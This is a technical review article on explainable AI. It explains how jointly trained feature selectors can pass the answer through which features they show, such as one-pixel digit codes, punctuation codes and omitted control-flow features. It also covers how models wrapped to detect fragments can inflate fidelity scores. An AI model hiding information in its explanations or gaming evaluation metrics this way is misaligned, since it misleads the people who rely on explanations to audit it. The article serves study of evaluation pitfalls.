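# How explanations trained for fidelity scores can smuggle in the answer

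## Scoring explanations by how well they predict the answer

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for a model's predictions. A classifier takes an input, such as a film review or a chest X-ray, and outputs a label. Modern classifiers have too many parameters for anyone to follow the computation by inspection. An explainer (a fixed procedure or a second trained model) produces something a person can read alongside the prediction.

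Explanations need testing because a bad one can do harm. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Many tests assume that if an explanation captures what mattered, someone who sees it should be able to predict the answer. But an explainer can pass these tests by transmitting the answer itself.

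### Selected features and free text

If a classifier labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive, one explainer might highlight the word "great", while another might write "The reviewer enjoyed the film and admired the cast." The highlight selects features of the input, in this case words, whereas the written sentence is free text and need not use any words from the review.

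Selected features have a simple notation, which Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, set out. The input $x$ has $d$ features and the label is $y$. A selector $e$ maps each input to a mask $e(x) \in \{0,1\}^d$, a list of yes-or-no marks in which 1 means "show this feature" and 0 means "hide it". If $x = [a, b, c]$ and the mask is $[0,1,1]$, the explanation is the pair

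$$x_{e(x)} = (e(x), [b, c]),$$

that is, the mask together with the values it leaves visible. Puli and colleagues keep the mask in the pair because the same number can mean different things in different places. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient; a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. This looks like bookkeeping, but it also means that whoever receives the explanation receives the mask.

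A predictor is a model that guesses the label from the features left visible. It can be the original classifier run on a cut-down input, a separate model, or one half of a matched pair. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, describes a 2016 design by Lei and colleagues in which one model extracts a snippet and a second model predicts the label from it. Lei and colleagues trained the two models jointly, so each could adapt to the other.

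Free-text explanations have no mask, so a simulator replaces the predictor. The simulator is a person or model that tries to predict the classifier's output, with or without seeing the explanation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. It can have either property without the other. For example, a classifier might label the review above positive because of its length. An explanation that highlights "great" would then be plausible but unfaithful.

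Early evaluations mostly measured plausibility. For explanations made of selected words, the usual method is to ask people to mark the words that support the label, then count the overlap with the explainer's choice. The human markings can be quite consistent. On the movie reviews in ERASER, annotators agreed with the majority marking at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). But DeYoung and colleagues point out that overlap with human choices does not establish that the model relied on those words.

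Researchers scored free-text explanations by their similarity to ones people had written. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a case where this goes wrong. If the correct answer is A but the model answers B, an explanation arguing for A will resemble the human one and score higher than one arguing for B, the answer the model gave.

Asking people to judge explanations directly raises a related problem, because when an explanation looks strange, they cannot tell whether the explainer has misdescribed a sensible model or correctly described a strange one. Dembinsky and colleagues add that human evaluation takes time and money and is prone to confirmation bias, especially when the system's own developers do the judging. They still regard it as the gold standard for testing whether an explanation helps people. For faithfulness, though, researchers wanted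 a test that checked explanations against the model itself, and a computer could score explanations by prediction over a whole dataset.

Some researchers went further and argued that the right architecture makes testing almost unnecessary. DeYoung and colleagues describe models that pass only an extracted snippet to the classifier as faithful "by construction", since the classifier sees nothing else. This is true of the classifier, but the selector that extracts the snippet has seen the whole review, and the argument doesn't cover what the selector used.

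### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A fidelity score is any score that rates an explanation by how well the answer can be predicted from it, or how badly without it. The two scores in ERASER cover one half of that definition each. Let $f(\hat y \mid x)$ be the probability the classifier gives to its own predicted label $\hat y$, let $\hat e$ be the selected words, and let $x \setminus \hat e$ be the review with those words deleted. In the notation of Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*,

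$$\text{sufficiency} = f(\hat y \mid \hat e) - f(\hat y \mid x),$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(\hat y \mid x) - f(\hat y \mid x \setminus \hat e).$$

Sufficiency is high when the selected words alone keep the classifier confident. This follows Hsia and colleagues, who reversed the sign of ERASER's definition, in which low is good. Comprehensiveness is high when deleting the selected words greatly reduces the classifier's confidence. In Hsia and colleagues' example, the classifier is 0.7 confident that our review is positive and 0.4 confident once the selected words are deleted, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. If the classifier were 0.6 confident given only the selected words, sufficiency would be −0.1.

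If the classifier's original confidence is $c$, sufficiency can be at most $1-c$ and comprehensiveness at most $c$, so their sum cannot exceed 1. Real explainers stay well below that limit. Hsia and colleagues tested several on movie reviews, each time keeping the top tenth of the words. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses on altered inputs, had a comprehensiveness of 0.38. Highlighting the words with the most "attention" (the classifier's internal weights on words) scored 0.18, and highlighting random words scored 0.01. So comprehensiveness does separate some methods from chance, which we can't say of a reader's impression.

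The classifier never trained on reviews with a tenth of their words cut out, or with only a tenth left, so its confidence on them may mean little. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by training a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete review, the words selected for some label, or the words left over after that selection (five cases when there are two labels). Their wrapped model passed complete reviews to the original classifier, but on fragments it output whatever confidence would maximise the score. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for the attention method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random highlighting. The highlighted words and the accuracy on the task did not change, so the increase reflected something other than the explanations.

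### Removing features and retraining

A natural repair is to let the model get used to damaged inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this for images under the name ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute an importance ranking of the pixels for every image in the training and test sets.
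2. Replace the top $t$ percent of pixels in each image with the average colour value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat for several values of $t$, with several training runs at each (Hooker and colleagues used five).

If $D_t$ is the altered dataset and $f_t$ the model trained on it, the quantity of interest is the drop

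$$\Delta_t = \mathrm{Acc}(f_0, D_0) - \mathrm{Acc}(f_t, D_t).$$

A good ranking removes the informative pixels first, so accuracy should fall steeply.

Hooker and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, make a strong case for retraining. Their standard network reached 76.68% accuracy on the original images. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images, rather than because the images had lost information.

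Hooker and colleagues showed the same thing on a small synthetic dataset with 16 features, of which 4 carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left. When they applied ROAR to real explainers, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking, though two that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

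Retraining has its own drawbacks. When two features carry the same information, the score may stay flat until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first posted in 2023 and revised for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias towards blurry importance maps in a benchmark that is still widely used, and traces that use through papers as recent as 2025.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) used ROAR and remarked in passing that the retrained model has extra cues, such as the positions of the missing pixels. If an explainer always blanks out a patch on the left for cats and on the right for dogs, the retrained model can learn to tell them apart from the position of the hole. This leak counts against the explainer in ROAR, because accuracy stays high when it should fall, but counts in its favour in the opposite test, which keeps the selected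 pixels and retrains on those.

### Simulator accuracy

Deleting the explanation from the input makes no sense when the explanation was never part of the input. For free text, Hase and colleagues therefore start from simulatability, which is how accurately a simulator predicts the model's output. Over $N$ inputs $x_i$ with model outputs $\hat y_i$ and explanations $\hat e_i$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\hat y \mid x, \hat e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, \hat e_i],$$

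where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the simulator, given both input and explanation, names the model's output, and 0 otherwise. The target is what the model answered, right or wrong. If the classifier mislabels a glowing review as negative, a simulator scores the point by answering "negative".

Unlike the predictor in the feature case, which gets only the visible features, this simulator gets the whole input along with the explanation, so for an easy review it would guess correctly without the explanation. Hase and colleagues therefore subtract the simulator's accuracy on the input alone, so that the explanation gets credit only for what it adds. Their leakage-adjusted score also corrects for explanations that simply restate the answer. To run the test at scale, they trained a language model as the simulator and checked it against human judgments.

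### Explaining the data and explaining a model

So far $y$ has sometimes been the true label and sometimes the model's output. The right choice depends on the question. For a bank that wants to know which facts about borrowers are associated with default, $y$ is whether each borrower defaulted. An auditor who wants to know why the bank's software refuses people needs $y$ to be the software's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

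Authors do not always distinguish the features a model uses from the features that are informative about the label, and ROAR is an example. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the importance estimates. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on image explanations, treats ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. A method could do well on ROAR by finding pixels that help identify cats, even if the original classifier ignored them.

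For the mathematics of the loophole, however, the choice makes no difference. Puli and colleagues write a fidelity score as a function $\alpha(q, e)$ of the selector $e$ and the joint distribution $q(y, x)$ of labels and inputs. A typical instance is the average log-probability that a predictor $p$ gives to the label,

$$\alpha(q, e) = \mathbb{E}_{q(y,x)}\left[\log p(y \mid x_{e(x)})\right].$$

Replacing the true label with the model's output changes only $q$ in the formula. The best attainable score may change, because true labels are often noisy, while a classifier's output is usually deterministic given its input. But a selector that can smuggle one kind of label through its mask can also smuggle the other.

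### What the scores reward

A fidelity score rises when the shown words are real evidence for the answer, but also when the choice of words, their positions or the phrasing of a sentence encodes the answer. Puli and colleagues cite explainers for handwritten digits that select one black background pixel, from which a predictor identifies the digit with over 90% accuracy.

Scores of this kind are common. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose automatic metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. They define fidelity as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Eighteen groups aim to measure it directly, and three more do so in part. Not all of these work by prediction, but the group that alters the input as the explanation directs, which includes the ERASER scores, has 75 publications, second only to comparison with a reference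 answer (119). Retraining scores have another 10. These figures count original proposals and don't measure how often people use each metric. They also provide little information about free-text explanations, for which only two groups have any reported use, neither of them simulator accuracy.

One of the smaller groups of metrics measures the mutual information between the explanation and the model's output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Higher values count as better, so an explainer that encoded the label in its explanation would score very well.

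Dembinsky and colleagues warn about circularity, where a metric may no longer reliably test an explainer that has optimised it. They also warn that perturbation and retraining scores can mislead, because features can be redundant and retraining alters the model. Their survey does not discuss encoding, where the choice of features carries information about the label beyond what the shown values carry. It cites the 2021 paper by Jethani and colleagues that reported the one-pixel digits, but describes it as a variant of perturbation testing that trains with random masks to make the model more stable.

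## How a selector can pass the answer through its choice of features

The one-pixel digit explainers came from joint training, in which a selector and a predictor learn together. This design is appealing partly because it is fast: a trained selector marks the important features in a single pass, while LIME has to query the classifier many times for every input it explains. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined two popular methods of this kind, L2X and INVASE, in *Have We Learned to Explain?* and proved that a selector that encodes the label in its mask can get the highest score.

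### Joint training

During training the selector works with probabilities rather than fixed choices. One round goes as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole input $x$ and computes how likely each feature is to be shown.
2. The training program draws a mask $s$ from these probabilities and hides every feature marked 0, which gives the masked input $m(x,s)$.
3. The predictor reads $m(x,s)$ and assigns a probability to each label.
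4. The program adjusts the predictor so that the correct label gets a higher probability, and adjusts the selector so that masks which led to good predictions become more likely.

Over many rounds this pushes up the objective

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_{\text{sel}}(s \mid x)}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\right].$$

The first term is the fidelity score. The second is a penalty, where $R(s)$ grows with the number of features shown and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the penalty.

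INVASE (Yoon et al., 2019) makes a separate random choice for each feature and sets the penalty $R(s)$ to the number of features shown, so an easy input can have a shorter explanation than a hard one. L2X (Chen et al., 2018) fixes a budget of $k$ features. It draws $k$ times from a distribution over the features and shows at most $k$ of them, because two draws can pick the same feature. The budget serves the same purpose as the penalty, so Jethani and colleagues treat the two methods as versions of one problem.

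Like ROAR, both methods train a new model, here the predictor, so that it adapts to inputs with most features missing. But the predictor trains only on this selector's masks, and it will learn any regularity they contain.

A short calculation shows what the objective pays for. Hold the selector fixed. The best possible predictor then outputs the true frequency of each label among all inputs that produce the same masked input. With that predictor in place, raising the fidelity score is the same as raising the mutual information between the label and the explanation, which splits into two parts:

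$$I(y;\, s, x_s) = I(y;\, s) + I(y;\, x_s \mid s),$$

where $x_s$ stands for the visible values. The second part is what those values add once the mask is known. The first is what the mask alone reveals about the label, and it earns exactly as much credit. An honest selector can also have some of the first part (reviewers may put praise and complaints in different places), so a positive value isn't proof of encoding. But the objective gives no reason to prefer evidence in the values to evidence in the mask, and the penalty gives a reason to prefer whichever needs fewer features.

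### The mask as a code

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An input has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum. The selector follows this rule:

| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | first feature, value 1 | 2 |
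| 0, 1 | second feature, value 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | second feature, value 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | nothing | 0 |

The selector shows only three of the eight feature values in the table, yet anyone who knows the rule can work out the label and the hidden values every time. Without the rule, someone who sees only the first feature has an even chance of guessing the second, so their best guess at the sum is right half the time. The rest of the accuracy comes from the rule, which the predictor can learn because the masked input shows which features are missing.

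Lemma 1 of Jethani and colleagues generalises this. Suppose the input has $d$ features and fully determines the label, which is one of $K \le d$ classes. Suppose also that the penalty increases with the number of features shown. Then, at the optimum of the joint objective, the selector shows at most one feature per input.

The proof is a counting argument. The number of different masks that show at most $n$ of $d$ features is

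$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{d}{i}.$$

To encode the class in its choice of features, the selector needs at least $K$ different masks. With $n=1$ there are $d+1$ masks, including the empty one, which is enough whenever $K \le d$. The selector reads the whole input, so it can classify the input and then show a feature assigned to that class. A predictor that has learned the assignment gives the right label a probability of 1, which maximizes the fidelity term. Showing more features would lower the score because of the penalty.

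The lemma limits the number of features, but it doesn't imply that every one-feature explanation is a code. If one feature did determine the label, showing it would be both honest and optimal. In photographs or reviews, however, no single pixel or word determines the label, so a perfect prediction from one feature has to use information from the mask.

A selector that picks one pixel from a 28 by 28 image has 784 possible choices, and ten are enough to encode which of the ten digits is the answer. With two pixels it has 306,936 choices, so a modest limit on the number of pixels selected does little to prevent the selector from encoding the answer.

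The spare capacity matters when the label is uncertain. If an X-ray is consistent with disease in 70% of cases, the best output is a probability of 0.7 rather than a definite yes. A third lemma in Jethani and colleagues' appendix handles this case by giving each mask its own list of class probabilities. The selector needs as many masks as there are lists to convey, and the same sum gives the number of features required. For a yes-or-no diagnosis with the risk rounded to the nearest percent, there are 101 levels, so one pixel of 784 is still enough. The predictor doesn't need the pixel's value, because it can look up the probability assigned to the pixel's position.

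### One pixel on MNIST

These lemmas describe the best solution, which training could in principle miss. Jethani and colleagues checked with MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained L2X with budgets from 1 to 200 pixels. An ordinary classifier given the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy, and they kept the smallest budget whose accuracy was within 5% of that. This is a sensible way to look for a concise explanation, and it selected a budget of one pixel, from which the predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy.

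The grey value of one pixel cannot separate ten digits that well. A separate evaluator, trained without the selector, did little better than chance on the same selections. L2X departs slightly from the lemma, which assumes that hidden pixels are replaced by a special marker that no real value can match. L2X instead multiplies them by zero, so a shown pixel with the value zero looks the same as a hidden one. The result suggests that this did not greatly hinder the selector in passing the answer.

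INVASE and a joint-training baseline that Jethani and colleagues built reached about 93% on the same images with less extreme selections. The baseline selected few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7, as one would expect from a code that uses the empty mask to select fewer features. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation with so many features. Joint training therefore doesn't reliably produce a one-pixel code, but it can do so with a published method on a standard dataset.

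### Missing control-flow features

A code can also supplement real evidence and leave out a feature that matters. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts the risk of death for patients who arrive with chest pain, and the records include troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to severity. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative.

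Troponin is a control-flow feature, meaning it determines which other features matter. A jointly trained selector can give the predictor the heart images for patients in the first group and the chest X-ray for patients in the second. The predictor can then infer which rule to apply from the test it receives. Troponin affects every prediction but never appears in an explanation, so a doctor reading the explanations could conclude that the model ignores it.

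Lemma 2 makes this precise for labels generated by a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree has its own rule for the label, and each rule uses a different set of features. For an input $x$, let $S(x)$ be the features used at its leaf and $T(x)$ the larger set that also includes the features consulted on the way there. A selector could show either set. Both let the predictor recover the correct probabilities, since the leaf's feature set identifies the leaf, so the fidelity term is the same. The difference between the two objectives is

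$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(|T(x)|) - R(|S(x)|)\right],$$

which is positive whenever the tree has control-flow features. Leaving them out wins by exactly the penalty saved. The argument depends on the sets being different: if two leaves used the same features, showing those features could not reveal which rule applied.

To test this in practice, Jethani and colleagues used three synthetic datasets of a kind on which L2X and INVASE had originally been tested. Each has eleven features, and the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas generates the label, so the eleventh feature is relevant to every input. L2X selected it for 24%, 31% and 62% of inputs in the three datasets, and INVASE for 41%, 47% and 38%. On the first dataset, INVASE's predictions were 71.3% accurate, while a method that always showed the eleventh feature reached 70.1%, so checking accuracy would not have revealed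 the omission.

The lemma predicts that the feature should never appear. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's departures to incomplete optimisation. L2X incurs no penalty for filling a place that its budget leaves free, so its training does not discourage it from selecting the feature. The 62% figure is consistent with this explanation. In the third dataset, both formulas use four features and the budget was five, so every input had a free place. In the other two datasets, the budget was four, and only the inputs governed by a two-feature formula had free places.

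### Early reports in text

Researchers working on text had described the failure earlier. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) tried to improve Lei and colleagues' 2016 design by having the selector first predict the label from the full text and then use that prediction to choose words. This raised accuracy, but they noticed that it also made cheating easy. The selector could highlight a period in positive reviews and a comma in negative ones. Or it could show the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other, which would meet any requirement that the explanation be short and sufficient to predict the label. They called this "degeneration" and argued that it could happen in any such pair of models if the selector could guess the label accurately.

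Yu and colleagues found evidence of this in beer reviews, where the task was to judge whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. When they limited Lei and colleagues' model to very short selections, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these reviews open with the colour, so the selector and predictor could use some colours to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. The colour words aren't conclusive evidence of this, since a reviewer may dislike a washed-out yellow. Accuracy also fell to 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the whole review, and Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that this use of colours had not generalised beyond the training reviews.

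In a second, more informative experiment, Yu and colleagues limited each selection to about eight words. They trained one model to predict the review's sentiment from those words and another to predict it from the rest. A model given the whole review was 87.1% accurate.

| Selection | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
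| Selector given a predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

Removing the words chosen by the label-informed selector hurt sentiment prediction less than removing random words, yet the chosen words alone predicted the sentiment almost as well as the whole review. Repetition could explain some of this if the reviews made each point more than once, but a selector that encodes the label in its choice of words explains both results. On a related set of reviews, giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1%, while the share of its selected words that people had also marked fell from 86% to 68%.

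Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treated explanation as communication. An explainer sends a few words to a "layperson", a simple model that has to recover the classifier's decision from them. They trained the two jointly and worried that this would produce what they called a trivial protocol, in which punctuation or common function words stand for the labels. To prevent this, they barred function words and gave the explainer access to the classifier's decision only part of the time.

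Treviso and Martins then varied how often the explainer could see the decision. On film reviews, the layperson's success rate rose from 93.0% when the explainer never saw the decision to 99.9% when it always did, while the entropy of the selected words, a measure of their variety, fell from 6.16 to 3.72. Other explainers had entropies above 9. The explanations now used a small set of words that stood for the two verdicts. Treviso and Martins concluded that the success rate does not capture the quality of an explanation, and they chose to show the explainer the decision 20% of the time.

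At that setting they also tested the messages on people. For film reviews, people recovered the classifier's decision 96.8% of the time, more often than with any other explainer tested. Anybody can interpret the selected words, such as "excellent" and "great", but that doesn't establish that they were the classifier's reasons. On the second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the trained layperson recovered 93.5% of decisions and people only 58.0%. A gap that large suggests that the two models shared a convention that people could not read. Word variety had barely changed on this task, so a check for repetitive words would have missed the problem.

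In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that a highlight that encodes the answer in its choice of words still counts as faithful "by construction", because the predictor sees only the selected words. But readers assume the highlight has a purpose, such as summarising the evidence, that doesn't match how it actually works. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases "Trojan explanations". Their examples include highlights that convey the label through the mask alone, through an arbitrary choice of characters (commas for one class, periods for another), or by showing nothing that points to any of the other classes.

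They also describe a subtler case in which the shown words look reasonable. The word "movie" is common in both good and bad reviews, so it normally does little to predict the label. But if the selector shows "movie" only when it finds "great" elsewhere in the text, "movie" becomes an excellent predictor of a positive label, while "great" stays hidden.

Jacovi and Goldberg tested how much information real masks reveal by training a separate model to predict a classifier's decision from the mask alone, without the words. For Lei and colleagues' method, this model was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the signal. For FRESH, a method that trains its selector and predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%. So masks carry some information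 about the label even without joint training, and on these datasets they carried more with it.

The punctuation code has since become a stock example. The period-and-comma version appeared as early as 2019, in a paper by Yu and colleagues. Hsia and colleagues repeat it in 2023 but credit the general problem to Treviso and Martins and to a later paper by Pruthi and colleagues. Jethani and colleagues, who worked mainly with images and tables of numbers, cite none of the three text papers and seem to have found the problem independently.

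### Ordinary training is enough

A selector can learn to pass the answer through its masks without any intent to deceive, although words like "cheating" and "Trojan" suggest otherwise. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to show one corner pixel slightly more often for 3s than for 8s. The predictor improves its score by giving 3 a higher probability whenever that pixel is visible. Masks that show the pixel for a 3 then score higher, so the next adjustment makes them more common, which makes the pixel a more reliable sign of a 3. Each step is ordinary gradient descent on the stated objective, and together the steps produce a code in which the pixel's visibility indicates the digit. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise describe the exploit as "unintentional" and as a valid path for current training methods.

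Training doesn't always find a code. Yu and colleagues expected the problem to be less visible with many classes, and less likely when the target is a numerical rating rather than a category, because a rating gives the selector more detailed feedback. Even so, they found suspect selections in a task with 19 classes. INVASE's selections on MNIST and the control-flow features that survived in the synthetic data also show that training can stop short of the optimum. But weak optimisation is poor protection, since better optimisation would bring the code back. Oosterhuis and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no method for selecting features separately for each input that could guarantee its selections carried no such extra information.

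## What exactly counts as encoding

A mask can reveal the label without encoding it. Suppose a selector always shows the first word of a review and adds the second only when the first isn't "great". One-word masks then coincide with positive reviews, but the word explains this, since anyone who sees "great" first already knows that the selector will stop there. A definition of encoding has to exclude this selector but include the one that signals a digit with a black pixel.

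In 2024, Puli et al. and Oosterhuis et al. each published a definition of encoding, apparently independently. Under both definitions, an explanation is encoding if knowing that the selector chose to show these values changes the prediction that the values alone support.

### Two routes from input to explanation

Because an explanation includes its mask, learning that it is $(v, a)$ means learning that the features in $v$ have the values $a$, and also that the selector chose $v$. Puli and colleagues write this as an equality between events:

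$$\{x : x_{e(x)} = (v,a)\} = \{x : e(x) = v\} \cap \{x : x_v = a\}.$$

An explanation can carry information about the label through the values of the features it shows or through which features the selector chose to show. The word "great" is evidence by its value because positive reviews contain it more often. If the selector shows a corner pixel only for images of 3s, then seeing that pixel is evidence that the image is a 3, whatever the pixel's colour.

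To isolate the selection route, let $E_v$ be 1 for inputs where the selector chooses $v$ and 0 for all others. An explanation encodes if there is a set of pairs $(v,a)$, occurring with positive probability, for which

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

In words, even after we fix the values of the features in $v$, the label still depends on whether the selector chose $v$. (The definition mentions a set of pairs because a continuous feature takes any exact value with probability zero.)

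For an explanation that doesn't encode, the two quantities agree almost everywhere:

$$P(y \mid x_{e(x)} = (v,a)) = P(y \mid x_v = a).$$

Puli and colleagues describe this as "what you see is what you get". Readers can treat the shown values as plain facts about the input and ignore how the selector picked them. Such an explanation can still be bad. For example, a selector that shows the same useless feature for every input can't encode, because $E_v$ never varies.

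A lemma in the paper's appendix splits the definition into two conditions, and encoding requires both:

- **Unpredictability:** the shown values don't settle whether the selector would choose $v$, so $P(E_v = 1 \mid x_v = a) < 1$.
- **Additional information:** the label has a different distribution when the selector chooses $v$ than when it doesn't, so $P(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a, E_v = 0)$.

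The selector that stops at "great" fails the unpredictability condition, so it doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues also give a selector that fails only the additional-information condition. Its input includes a random number unrelated to anything else, and it shows the first feature when that number is positive and the second feature otherwise. Nobody could predict the choice from the shown value, but the choice adds no information about the label. This selector therefore doesn't encode either, although its explanations are arbitrary.

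### An example with three bits

Puli and colleagues use a small example whose input is three independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label $y$ equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 1$, and equals $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c = 0$. The selector shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. It never shows $c$, which is a control-flow feature like troponin in the chest-pain example.

Suppose the explanation shows $a$. Going by the value alone, there is an even chance that $c = 1$, in which case $y$ matches $a$ with probability 0.9. Otherwise $y$ follows $b$, which has nothing to do with $a$, and the match is a coin toss:

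$$P(y = a \mid a) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.7.$$

But the selector shows $a$ only when $c = 1$, so once we know the selection,

$$P(y = a \mid a,\ \text{selector chose } a) = 0.9.$$

If the selector had chosen $b$ instead, the probability that $y$ matches $a$ would be 0.5. The label depends on the selector's choice even with the value of $a$ fixed, so the explanation counts as encoding. By symmetry, the same is true when the selector chooses $b$.

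In this example, the mask alone gives no information about the label, because it reveals only $c$, and $y$ is 1 half of the time whether $c$ is 0 or 1. The mask-only part of the split of mutual information from the joint-training objective is therefore zero, and Jacovi and Goldberg's mask-only test would score at chance. Yet the same test would flag the harmless selector that stops at "great". Encoding depends on the information that the mask adds to the values, which can't be determined from a mask-only score, whether high or low.

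### Position, prediction and control flow

Puli and colleagues collect the examples in the literature into three types and prove that each meets their definition under stated conditions.

In position-based encoding, the selector conveys the answer through the position of the feature it shows. In their example, a doctor has to tell bacterial pneumonia from a common cold using patient records. The selector reads the whole record and shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Height has no bearing on pneumonia, so a reader who uses only its value can do no better than the base rate. But a predictor that has learned the selector's rule can diagnose as accurately as one that reads the full record. The one-pixel digits are another example.

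Prediction-based encoding is harder to see, because the shown words look like evidence. The selector first predicts the label from the whole input, then shows a feature whose value, taken alone, suggests the same label. Suppose each review describes the writer's day and the film, in either order. The fourth word can be "terrible" in both orders, but it describes the film only when the film comes first. Take a review that begins "My day was terrible" and then calls the film "not great". The selector uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but it shows only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a negative review when seen alone. A reader can't tell whether "terrible" refers to the film, but a predictor that has learned when the selector shows "terrible" can predict the label without that information.

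Predicting first doesn't guarantee encoding. The proof for this type assumes that the shown value doesn't determine whether the selector would choose that feature, and that the inputs for which the selector does choose it are more likely than the rest to have the label in question.

In marginal encoding, the selector uses a control-flow feature to decide which features to show, then hides the control-flow feature. The three-bit selector and the one that hides troponin both do this. The shown features have to mean different things under the hidden feature's two values, as $a$ does in the three-bit example.

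To check the types numerically, Puli and colleagues built one selector of each type on a five-bit version of the example, with two bits of noise added. They fitted decision trees to estimate both conditions of the lemma. From the shown values, the trees predicted the selector's choice with only 61% accuracy for the position-based selector and 51% for the other two. The label distribution also shifted with the choice for all three selectors, most of all for the position-based one.

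Marginal encoding can occur without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention model for data in which the third input determines whether the label's probability depends on the first or the second. With suitable weights, the model's predictions approach the true probabilities, and its highest attention always falls on the first or second input. An explanation that highlights only the most-attended input therefore omits the third, even though every prediction depends on it.

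### Leaked labels and leaked features

Oosterhuis and colleagues define the failure by way of its absence. In the notation used so far, their selector has no "label leakage" if, for every explanation that can occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a) = P(y \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selector chose } v).$$

This is the condition that Puli and colleagues derive for explanations that don't encode. The two definitions differ only in scope, because Puli and colleagues assign each input one fixed mask, while Oosterhuis and colleagues let the selector choose at random. In a thought experiment, Oosterhuis and colleagues compare two explanations that look exactly alike, one from the selector and one from a mask drawn uniformly at random. If there is no label leakage, both should lead to the same prediction.

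The phrase "label leakage" has at least two other uses in this literature. Hase and colleagues apply it to free text that gives away the answer, and a 2023 paper on attribution methods applies it to explainers that have access to the true label. "Encoding" is the less ambiguous word for what a mask does.

Oosterhuis and colleagues then add a second requirement. A selector has no feature leakage if knowing its choice doesn't change the distribution of the hidden values:

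$$P(x_{-v} \mid x_v = a) = P(x_{-v} \mid x_v = a,\ \text{selector chose } v),$$

where $x_{-v}$ stands for the features outside $v$. They give two reasons for wanting this. If the choice reveals hidden values, the selector hasn't really excluded those features. And since features are normally correlated with labels, they argue, a leak about features will also be a leak about the label.

Their Corollary 2.5 turns both requirements into a single condition on the selector. It has neither kind of leakage if and only if

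$$P(\text{selector chose } v \mid x_v) = P(\text{selector chose } v \mid x_v, x_{-v}, y)$$

for every possible selection. The probability of a selection may depend only on the values that the selection shows.

Bayes' rule is enough to see why. For the label,

$$P(y \mid x_v,\ \text{chose } v) = P(y \mid x_v)\cdot\frac{P(\text{chose } v \mid x_v, y)}{P(\text{chose } v \mid x_v)}.$$

The choice leaves the label's distribution unchanged exactly when the fraction equals 1, that is, when the probability of choosing $v$ doesn't depend on $y$ given $x_v$. Replacing $y$ with the hidden values gives the condition for feature leakage.

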